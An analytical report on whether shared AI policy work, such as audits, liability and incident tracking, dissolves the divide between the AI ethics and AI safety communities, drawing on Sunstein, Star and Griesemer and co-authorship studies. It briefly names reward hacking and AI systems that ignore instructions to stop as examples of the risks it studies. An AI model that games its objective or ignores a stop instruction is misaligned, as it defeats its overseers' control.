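# Whether day-to-day AI policy work dissolves the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

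## The two camps and the claim that policy work merges them

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who want to limit the harm from artificial intelligence but have long disagreed about which harms matter most. The ethics camp prioritizes present and unequally shared harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, while the safety camp prioritizes severe harms from highly capable AI, such as the misuse of a model to make weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Members of both camps draft laws and codes, write standards, run public institutes and lobby on bills. Some writers on AI policy hold that this policy work brings the camps closer because both end up asking for the same things. A stronger version of the claim is that the work removes most of their disagreement.

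Whether policy work merges the two camps also matters to people outside them. Arnold and Toner (2024) warned in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the camps' attacks on each other help technology companies that oppose any controls on AI.

### What each camp fears and asks for

Much of what the ethics camp fears has already happened. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 US advocacy organisations, wrote to House Democrats in July 2026 about AI systems that had advised landlords to exclude qualified Black and Latino renters, and others that had wrongly ended public benefits for people with disabilities. In the letter, the coalition also explained how such harm can reinforce itself. "Predictive policing" software sends officers to a neighbourhood, the extra officers record more crime there, and the new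 records lead the software to send still more officers.

The camp's intellectual roots are in algorithmic bias research, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Its researchers mostly publish at two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field stands out for the central place it gives to the experience of the communities that AI affects. A typical demand is mandatory bias testing, with independent auditors checking systems used in decisions such as housing, hiring and credit. The Leadership Conference asked for this, and the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) supports, would also require independent audits for discrimination.

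The worst outcomes that the safety camp fears have not happened, and its members want to act before they do. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the worry to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that ever more efficient machines might come to dominate people. The modern version owes most to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if someone built a machine far more intelligent than any human. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned part of this philosophy into a technical agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

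*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the safety camp's social history through a network that has grown since the early 2000s around effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good one can with the resources one has. Many in the network also hold to longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today. On that view, even a small chance of human extinction outweighs a great deal else. People in the camp typically want governments to keep track of the most capable AI systems and the large pools of computing power used to produce them.

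Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that the safety camp treats the problem as one of control, while the ethics camp treats it as one of justice. In their account, the ethics camp complains that focusing on speculative catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. The safety camp complains that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to build from.

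The names of the camps are ambiguous. Longtermism is itself an ethical theory, and an arrest caused by a biased algorithm is a safety problem for the person arrested. Wang shows how this ambiguity affects legal texts. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treats protection from discrimination as part of making a system safe, whereas California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, concerned models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Two groups that both campaign for "safe AI" may therefore want quite different laws.

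### The quarrel of 2023

The hostility between the two camps predates public interest in it. In November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), who recounts the remark, thinks it is exaggerated but closer to the truth than one would wish.

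The quarrel became front-page news the next spring. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in the safety camp, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It cited a dozen pieces of research to support the statement that such systems pose profound risks, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper from the ethics camp about the risks of ever larger language models.

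Three of that paper's authors objected within days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethical AI research, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's backers. She added that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender also criticised the letter on Twitter, and Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not mean claiming that its authors supported the letter.

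Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) agreed that the world must also address the harms AI is already causing. But the executives' signatures reinforced an existing suspicion in the ethics camp that talk of extinction makes a firm's products look powerful and draws regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and pay.

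Even when relations were at their worst, the two camps disagreed less about the tools of regulation than about their purpose. Further down, the pause letter also calls for independent audits, a certification system and liability when AI causes harm. Civil rights groups ask for audits and liability too. Mitchell's complaint was about which harms the letter put first.

### The claim, in two strengths

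That gap between tools and purposes gives the idea that policy work merges the camps two possible meanings.

The weak version of the claim is that policy work produces tools both camps support, possibly for different reasons, while the divide remains. Stix and Maas (2021) put this most clearly in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a practice without agreeing on the principles behind it. They propose that scholars with near-term and long-term concerns can cooperate on selected policy projects while keeping their different views.

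The strong version of the claim is that policy work ends the divide. People who spend years on the same bills and standards would come to rank the dangers alike, or would at least stop belonging to separate camps. Writers tend to suggest this rather than assert it. Arnold and Toner list policies that each camp can support "for their own reasons", which is the weak claim, and then hope that working for those policies could help bridge the divide. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, goes further and says that the camps differ in vocabulary and intellectual style, but that these differences "don't seem to matter" for policy recommendations.

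Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a newsletter piece by a self-described member of the safety camp, offers something closer to evidence. It points out that both communities supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. This is a fair point in favour of the weak claim but does little for the strong one, because both texts are long and cover many kinds of harm, so a person can support either for the sake of a few pages.

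### Three tests

To tell the claims apart, one has to ask of any piece of policy work whether the camps back the same tools, whether they agree on which harms come first, and whether they work in the same organisations and coalitions. The weak claim requires only that they back the same tools. The strong claim also requires that they agree on priorities, and sharing organisations and coalitions without that agreement would not be a real merger.

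An invented example shows how the two camps can support the same bill and still disagree about how to use it. A state senator introduces a bill that makes companies hire outside auditors before they sell an AI system in the state. A tenants' union testifies in favour because its members have lost flats to biased screening software. A biosecurity charity does the same because its staff fear that a chatbot will one day help somebody grow a pathogen. The bill passes, and the new audit office has the money to oversee twenty audits in its first year. The union wants all twenty used on software for housing, hiring and benefits, while the charity wants them all used on the largest language models.

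The example is a success on tools, since both groups wanted audits, got them, and would lobby for them again. Their priorities have not changed, and they now have the same argument over the budget instead of in hearings. A compromise of ten audits each would not show agreement either, because both groups might accept it and still think the other group's ten were wasted. Better evidence for the strong claim would be a union director who, after a year of joint work, argued to the union's members that some of the money *should* go to pathogens. The example leaves membership open, as the two groups may have run one campaign from a shared office or never spoken to each other.

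Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, draw a similar distinction for research between bridging problems, worldviews and communities. Their own evidence covers only problems. They expect work on shared problems to bring the communities closer over time, which is a modest form of the strong claim. They also doubt that a full merger is desirable, because separate communities can pursue lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. So if policy work doesn't merge the camps' priorities or membership, it has not necessarily failed.

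Shared membership may not mean the camps have merged, either, because mere coexistence can look just like unity from outside. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it "compartmentalized coexistence" when the camps share a conference, a committee or a document, but each pursues its own agenda and avoids the hard questions.

### Was there ever a binary?

The claim that policy work merges the two camps assumes that there are two camps. In an essay that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender rejected the word "schism" because it implies a whole that later broke apart, and she argued that no such whole had existed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the division into two was never accurate.

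In the stereotypes Bristow and colleagues describe, an ethics person cares only about social harms, blames them on society and thinks recent AI is hype, while a safety person cares only about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype. They reply that real opinions vary on many questions, including whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how far anyone can steer the technology. An answer to one of these questions may correlate with a camp, but plenty of people hold combinations that fit neither. One example is Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who objected to being cited in the pause letter but had argued in print that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war.

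There are also more than two groups. Security professionals, open-source developers, investors and people outside rich countries all have stakes in the debate, and political loyalties cut across these groups. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) made a similar argument, that researchers overemphasised the split between near-term and long-term issues and treated a spectrum as two categories. Bristow and colleagues add that news and social media overstate the conflict. They fear, as Stix and Maas did, that people who are told often enough that they belong to opposing sides will begin to act that way.

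This argument is persuasive about opinions, though it relies on reasoning and examples rather than a survey. It is less persuasive about social ties. Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five research collaborations stay within one camp, and people can hold overlapping views and still never meet. Bristow and colleagues also concede some real differences. They wrote in 2024 that safety people generally thought continued progress would eventually make uncontrollable AI agents possible, while ethics people thought the chance of this was negligible in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their values. Safety research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research focuses first on those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

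Because the divide is partly caricature, it may seem to dissolve when people simply meet, which complicates the claim about policy work. Suppose the director of the tenants' union believed that everyone at the biosecurity charity thought discrimination trivial. Two meetings about the audit bill correct the mistake, and relations warm. An observer might report that policy work had dissolved the divide, even though neither group has changed its ranking of harms and a social occasion might have had the same effect. The people who volunteer for a joint campaign are also probably those who never fitted the stereotype, so their harmony is weak evidence about colleagues who did not join.

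Warmer relations are therefore weak evidence for the strong claim. Bristow and colleagues accept that people really do differ over how likely a loss of control is and whose interests to put first. Better evidence would compare the same people's views on these questions before and after the policy work began.

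## Why people who disagree about AI risk can back the same policy tool

In the invented example of the audit bill, a tenants' union and a biosecurity charity testified for the same law out of very different fears. Outside AI, legal scholars have described the same pattern among judges, and sociologists have described it among the staff and collectors of a zoology museum. Their accounts suggest how people come to agree on a tool and where that agreement is likely to fail.

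### Agreement without shared principles

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked how judges can decide cases together when they disagree about the nature of liberty or equality. Judges have many cases, little time, and colleagues they must go on working with. Sunstein argued that they agree on a result and a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper justification unsettled. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement, the concept Stix and Maas borrowed. Legislators and voters reach such agreements too. For example, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons, one out of duty to nature, another because species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because some obscure species may yield a medicine.

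Sunstein opens with Stephen Breyer explaining why the US Sentencing Commission based its guidelines for punishing federal crimes on past practice. The commission couldn't work out from first principles what each crime deserves, Breyer said, because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He said anyone who doubted this could rank all the crimes and compare the list with their friends' lists. The two AI camps are also arguing about a ranking, and agreeing on tools lets them postpone that argument.

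People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Most people think murder is wrong, for instance, but disagree about abortion. Sunstein notes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving people who took no part in the bargain to decide what the words mean. According to Sunstein, people can get past a dispute over an abstraction by moving to something more particular.

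Stix and Maas set two conditions for using this approach in AI policy. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because no decisive answer is near or because nobody has time to reason it through. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both groups want to address. Stix and Maas assume that AI meets both conditions, and they admit that others might disagree. The factual part of the disagreement may also become easier to resolve as each new generation of AI systems provides evidence about what such systems can do, though this evidence cannot settle whose interests should come first.

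They sketch four areas where the conditions might hold: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities watch and steer people. People may want limits on this last technology for very different reasons. Someone in the ethics camp may want them because companies and governments already use it to profile people. Someone in the safety camp may fear that a future generation will use it to impose its values on all later ones. Both could support the same privacy law. A summary of the proposal in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) also lists auditing systems among the policy tools the two groups could study together.

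Stix and Maas expect a united front to influence policymakers more, since policymakers may otherwise treat the field as a collection of interest groups. One precedent they cite is the community of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting them. Those scientists stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals. But they had come together to oppose one weapon system, so they are an imperfect model for groups that fear different things.

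Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal can fail in three ways. An agreement may be brittle, because nobody has examined its limits and a new question can suddenly break it. It may also come too early, and the camps may then never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another policy. And it may be too vague to matter. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits people to almost nothing, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call a vague agreement the worst of both worlds, since it discourages open debate without producing action.

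Governments sometimes agree about AI only in vague terms. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared the United States, the European Union and China and found that all three talk about safety, risk and accountability but have fundamentally different regulatory frameworks. The AI ethics and AI safety camps could likewise use the same terms while supporting different rules.

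### Sharing an object instead of an agreement

Cooperation may need even less than Sunstein's modest agreement. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, founded in 1908, whose contributors had different goals. Its first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted data on how the environment limits where species live. The amateur collectors wanted to go camping and preserve Californian wildlife, the university wanted money and prestige, and the trappers wanted to get paid.

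Grinnell gave the collectors strict instructions for labelling a specimen and recording its habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook, but he did not try to give them a common purpose. A collector could follow the instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory, and Grinnell could use the results to develop it. Star and Griesemer observe that such methods specify how people work without specifying why.

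Star and Griesemer use the term "boundary object" for something that different groups can adapt to their own needs but still recognise as the same thing, such as the specimens, forms and maps at the natural history museum they studied. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. A public database of AI incidents could work in the same way. A civil rights lawyer could search it for landlords whose software rejects Black applicants, and a safety researcher could search it for systems that ignored instructions to stop. They would need to agree on the fields in the reporting form, which is much easier than agreeing on which incidents matter most.

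The comparison has limits. Alexander had money and power over appointments, and Grinnell could refuse specimens that came without proper notes, but no one has that sort of authority over both AI camps. Most of the museum's participants also shared the goal of preserving California's nature. And a boundary object has to be in use, so an audit that exists only in a campaign leaflet does not yet qualify. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a guide to the concept, stresses Star's later point that such objects arise when people with different interests have a specific need to work together.

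Star later complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that other scholars had focused on the looseness of boundary objects and neglected the rest of the idea. In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, Star warned that people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", try over time to standardise these objects. This is a problem for AI policy because standardising is a large part of what regulators do.

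### Six tools that both camps could support

Arnold and Toner, both then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list six policies that might satisfy both camps. They mostly defend each one in terms that anyone worried about AI could accept. Separated by camp, the reasons are roughly these:

| Tool | Why the ethics camp might want it | Why the safety camp might want it |
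|---|---|---|
| Public-sector expertise | Agencies that enforce housing or employment law need staff who can challenge a software vendor | Governments cannot oversee the most capable systems without people who understand them |
| Measurement science | Standard tests make it harder to hide bias behind a flattering statistic | Reliable tests could reveal a dangerous capability before release |
| Third-party audits | A company should not clear its own product of discrimination | A company in a hurry to release a model should not be the judge of its dangers |
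| Incident tracking | A public record turns scattered complaints into evidence of a pattern | Small failures now may show how more powerful systems will fail |
| Disclosure | Outsiders can see what data and tests lie behind a decision about them | Governments get early warning of what companies are building |
| Liability | Injured people can claim compensation | The threat of a claim makes developers careful in advance |

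To increase government expertise, Arnold and Toner want higher public salaries, proper funding for agencies and faster federal hiring. They complain that risk assessments depend on "red teamers", who try to provoke a system into misbehaving but whose results others cannot reproduce. Volunteers already collect reports of AI incidents, but Arnold and Toner want a government-backed system with powers to investigate, like those in aviation. They would also require companies to disclose information such as their training data, internal test results and risk management practices. The EU has since written commitments to outside evaluation and incident reporting into its code for general-purpose AI models.

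The two camps depend on each tool in different ways. Under liability law, for example, someone who loses a flat because of faulty software can sue and receive money. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the damages would exceed anything its developer could pay, and few people might survive to sue. Liability therefore helps the safety camp mainly by deterring companies from taking risks, and a company that can lose no more than its own assets may not be deterred enough. A safety advocate could support the same liability bill as a civil rights lawyer and still think it inadequate without some form of approval before release.

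In the article, Arnold and Toner argued for cooperation that had not yet happened. Drawing on their own research and on conversations with advocates, they wrote that the policies could "potentially" appeal to people with different views. They reported existing support from both camps for only two of the six policies, audits and liability, and on liability they said only that the camps "seem to agree in broad strokes".

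### One audit, step by step

Audits have the clearest support from both camps, so they are a good place to look for where agreement ends. Suppose the state in the earlier example has passed its audit law. One company sells a large language model, and a second uses it to build software that scores people applying to rent a flat. The law requires an independent audit for "unreasonable risk to the public" before the product goes on sale.

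The union and the charity agree that the companies should not simply choose a friendly auditor. Arnold and Toner suggest an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The developer might still pay the auditor, but a public board would license it and check its work. Arnold and Toner also suggest that federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor has certified them. The union and the charity can agree on all this without mentioning race or pathogens. Sunstein recommends this kind of agreement, which specifies what will happen but leaves out the deeper reasons for it.

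The camps' different priorities return when someone has to decide what the auditor will test. The union wants the auditor to submit thousands of pairs of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's name or neighbourhood, and compare the scores. The charity wants biologists to spend several weeks trying to get the underlying model to help them grow a pathogen. These tests need different staff and data, and the union cares about the screening software as landlords use it, while the charity cares about the model behind it. If the auditor has 1,000 hours and each test takes 700, it can't complete both, so somebody has to choose between them.

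A larger budget would ease this conflict, and some work would serve both groups. Arnold and Toner want auditors to look at a company's risk management as well as its products. An auditor could check, for example, whether the company investigates complaints and keeps records of its tests. But auditors need a list of risks to review how a company manages them, and the union and the charity would put different risks at the top.

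Money does not help much in deciding what counts as failing a bias test. For example, a test might show that the software approves 70 per cent of white applicants and 62 per cent of Black applicants with otherwise identical applications. If 50,000 Black applicants a year go through the software, that gap of eight percentage points means 4,000 extra refusals. People can still disagree about how large a gap to allow, but they can see how large it is and how many applicants it affects.

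The pathogen test is harder to interpret because the harm has not happened. The auditor might report that the model helped novices complete one more step of a laboratory procedure than a search engine did. The charity estimates that this raises the yearly chance of an attack by one in a million, and that an attack would kill 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of ten deaths a year. The union's director may think the true probability is a thousand times lower, which would mean one expected death a century. Or she may reject the multiplication because she thinks a guess about a possible attack should not outweigh 4,000 refusals that are certain to happen. The two groups could accept every measurement in the auditor's report and still disagree about whether the product had failed.

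The legislature left this decision to the audit office when it wrote "unreasonable risk". So the law settles who audits but is vague about what an audit is for. Stix and Maas would want the legislature to name the tests in the bill. That would make the agreement more honest, but the two groups would then have to argue about the tests before the bill passed, while either could still withdraw its support. A sponsor who needs both groups may well prefer the vague wording.

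### Which beliefs negotiation can change

The strong claim that policy work ends the divide requires more than a bargain over test hours. Political scientists have studied whether rivals in policy disputes come to think alike, often using the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) sets out the framework's assumptions and the evidence for them.

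The framework divides beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are basic values. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field of policy, and secondary beliefs concern narrower matters such as the design of a particular rule. People who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions form a coalition, and the line-up of coalitions tends to stay much the same for a decade or so. A coalition will give up secondary beliefs before it admits a weakness in its policy core beliefs. On this view, the design of an audit is secondary and therefore negotiable, while beliefs about whether discrimination or catastrophe is the more important problem probably belong to the policy core. Years of joint drafting could produce many compromises on audits without changing which problem each side puts first.

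Rivals also tend to exaggerate each other's power and malice. This is called the "devil shift" in the framework, and the quarrel of 2023 looks like an example.

The framework allows coalitions to learn from each other. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought this most likely when conflict is moderate, since people ignore an opponent who poses no threat and harden their positions against one who poses a large threat. A forum also helps if it is prestigious enough to draw professionals from both sides and follows professional norms. Learning is easier when a problem has accepted theory and numerical data. The bias test above fits that last condition much better than any estimate of when humans might lose control of AI.

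One good reason not to treat the framework as disproving the strong claim is that its predictions have a mixed record. Weible and Nohrstedt cite a study of Danish pharmacy policy in which rival coalitions learned from each other about secondary matters, as expected, but also, unexpectedly, about policy core beliefs, so core beliefs evidently can change.

The other reason is that the two camps may not be rival coalitions. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* (2025), a conference paper that Maya Müller-Perron co-wrote, applies the framework to US policy under President Biden. It identifies two coalitions, one in favour of minimal regulation and the other of stricter controls. Under that division, the tenants' union and the biosecurity charity would probably be allies. The kind of organisation someone works for may not matter much either. Lake's (2026) master's thesis on the EU's 2020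 consultation on AI found clusters of belief that spanned industry and civil society.

If support for strict regulation is the policy core, the framework might instead treat the order in which to tackle harms as a secondary question within one coalition, and so open to negotiation. That seems plausible for people whose main concern is that companies face too few rules, but less so for someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, or for someone who regards that belief as a distraction from racism. For them, the ranking of harms is close to a basic value, and having a common opponent would not make it secondary.

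### What a shared banner may cost

Brian Chen (2023) argues in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that agreement on tools, assumed harmless so far, can hurt the people who care most about present harms. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was responding to a November 2023 speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats against vulnerable groups. Many people welcomed the mention of current harms. Chen thought it was smart politics, but worried about putting all these harms under the heading of safety.

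Chen worries that making safe AI the goal leads naturally to testing systems, setting standards and requiring reports. Such measures make a system work better without changing its purpose. An audit can find that tenant-scoring software treats two groups unequally, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks landlords should not collect all this data, or to a worker whose employer uses AI to watch every minute of a shift. Chen wants policy to address constant surveillance and the declining power of workers, because he thinks these are what make AI profitable.

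He draws a parallel from *The First Civil Right*, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that the phrase made lawful violence seem acceptable, so reformers tried to modernise the police instead of challenging what the police did. In her account, this eventually led to a larger prison system with better procedures.

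Arnold and Toner's list, which appeared nine months later, fits Chen's description fairly well. None of the six tools bans a use of AI or gives workers a say in how employers use it, although heavy liability could make some products too expensive to sell. Similarly, Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* found that memos from the Biden and Trump administrations agreed on several points but disagreed on equity protections and on notices to people affected by AI. Both matter a great deal to the ethics camp, and a coalition that pursued only the points of agreement would have dropped them.

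However, civil rights groups such as the Leadership Conference and its allies asked for audits for their own reasons, and the safety camp did not impose audits on them. Supporters of an audit bill can also demand a ban, and repeated failed audits would be useful evidence for one. Stix and Maas expect each group to keep some projects the other does not share. Chen himself accepts that AI should be safe and that people are doing valuable work to reduce bias. His historical parallel is also a single case, in which the government chose the banner and had its own reasons to favour the police.

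The strongest form of the objection is that advocates have limited time and attention. An organisation with three lobbyists can't run every campaign at once, and the campaign with the most allies may crowd out a more ambitious one. Members of the safety camp who want to halt the training of more powerful models have the same problem. An audit system assumes that companies will keep building the models, so these members could also win the shared tool without getting the halt they wanted most.

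### Telling the theories apart

All of these accounts are compatible with the union and the charity testifying for the same bill, so joint testimony can't show which account is right. The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens afterwards.

If Sunstein's idea describes the camps well, their support should be steadiest for specific provisions and should break over questions the original bargain did not cover. Star and Griesemer's work points to trouble at a more definite moment, when officials turn a loose idea such as "audit" into a standard form with fixed tests. The groups could still cooperate after that if each found something it could use in the form. Neither account requires anyone to change how they rank harms.

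The advocacy coalition framework predicts that groups will bargain a lot over test hours and thresholds, while their priorities stay stable for about a decade. If Chen is right, ethics organisations will still put present harms first after several years of joint campaigns, but they will ask for more audits and fewer bans.

The strong claim is true only if the rankings themselves converge. Of these accounts, only the advocacy coalition framework explains how they could, through learning between rivals, and it treats such learning about core beliefs as unusual. Such learning is most likely where professionals from both camps meet regularly, with good data and without too much hostility, so convergence depends heavily on how often they meet.

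## How much contact researchers and policy staff of the two camps have

How often the two camps meet is much easier to measure in research than in policy work. Researchers' papers are a public record of whom they write with and respond to, and two teams have analysed thousands of them. People who draft bills or run public institutes leave less of a record, and only a few surveys and interview studies have included them.

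### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and discarded papers that matched none of them. They then used a language model to remove papers that used the terms but were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

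Roytburg and Miller used the same terms to assign each paper to a camp. They divided the number of safety terms in the paper by the total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with only safety terms scored 1, a paper with only ethics terms scored 0, and anything in between counted as "mixed". They scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers. Then they built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

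Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of links in this network join two authors from the same camp. Random pairing between two groups of roughly equal size would give about half, so the separation looks large. But they also report that 51 per cent of the authors (2,328 of 4,564) are mixed. If half the authors belong to neither camp, links between two safety authors or two ethics authors are unlikely to make up four-fifths of the total.

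The explanation may be that Roytburg and Miller either left mixed authors out of the overall calculation or assigned each one to a camp. They found that 73.5 per cent of the links involving a safety author went to another safety author, and that 68.2 per cent of those involving an ethics author went to another ethics author. If there were 1,000 links between safety authors, these rates would imply 361 links between safety and ethics authors and 773 between ethics authors. That makes 1,773 links within a camp out of 2,134, or 83.1 per cent. This calculation works only because it has no mixed category, and it also reproduces the overall figures they give after removing the 100, 200 and 300 best-connected authors.

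If the study left out researchers who used both camps' terms, the 83.1 per cent figure describes only people who never used the other camp's terms, who were bound to look the most separate. If it assigned them to the camp whose terms they used more, someone whose terms were 55 per cent safety counted as a safety researcher, and a paper with a colleague at 45 per cent counted as crossing the divide. Either way, the figure doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one camp.

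The 51 per cent figure also needs caution. It fits Bristow and colleagues' argument that many people belong to neither stereotype, but a safety researcher with ten papers counts as "mixed" after using the word "misinformation" once. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed.

The method is also partly circular, because authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. Two people who have written all their papers together must have the same score. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with randomly shuffled labels, but this doesn't remove the problem, since shuffling breaks the connection between co-authors' labels.

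The labels are least reliable for people who write about policy, because "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. If a paper on licensing powerful models contains "existential risk", "AI misuse", "AI governance" and "AI regulation", it scores 0.5 and counts as mixed, even if the biosecurity researcher who wrote it is firmly in the safety camp.

Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding is that a few people account for most of the connections between the camps. In their abstract, including the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, they attribute more than 85 per cent of bridging connections to 5 per cent of *papers*, but their results concern *authors*. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1 per cent of those chains ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When they shuffled the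 "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few authors have many collaborators.

The distances between researchers also suggest less separation than the headline figure does. Chains of at most five links connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6 per cent of safety pairs and 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be connected this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Some separation remains, because 21.5 per cent of cross-camp pairs would be connected if the camp labels were shuffled.

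### Whether papers engage with the other camp

People can also have contact by reading and answering each other's work. In a study they revised in autumn 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this contact in 3,555 papers, which they sorted by source instead of by vocabulary. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They included the websites because the safety camp publishes much of its work outside conferences.

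A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other camp's positions or the tension between the camps. The other was for integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both in one framework. Treating 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
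|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Across both camps, 95.4 per cent of papers are disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 fall under coexistence, 59 under critical bridging (stating disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together) and 32 under radical confrontation (trying to discredit the other camp).

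Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't show whether a refusal took place. A paper on how to stop a robot from damaging itself while it learns counts as disengaged, even though hiring discrimination has little relevance to its topic. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. The 95.4 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that researchers are avoiding each other, though it is good evidence that the two camps' research rarely connects.

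Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other camp. Some argue, for example, that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that real systems often lack, or that talk of future catastrophe hides harm already happening. The difference is statistically significant, though it rests on 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. Safety papers more often fall into coexistence, which can mean borrowing a topic such as fairness without discussing what ethics researchers say about it. Coexistence doesn't necessarily involve more contact than confrontation, since a critic has at least had to deal with the other side's argument.

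Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores behind these counts by scoring 272 of the papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own score when they found the explanations persuasive, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. They call the final agreement substantial, but the first pair of figures better indicates whether independent readers would sort the papers in the same way.

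The 272 papers included every paper that the model had first placed in a rare mode, but only 100 of those it had labelled disengaged. Even if all 100 labels had been correct, about 3 per cent of all the papers labelled disengaged could still be wrongly labelled. That would mean roughly 100 overlooked papers, a lot compared with the 163 that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found. The broad result would still hold, since more than nine papers in ten would remain disengaged.

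### Governance and audits in the two literatures

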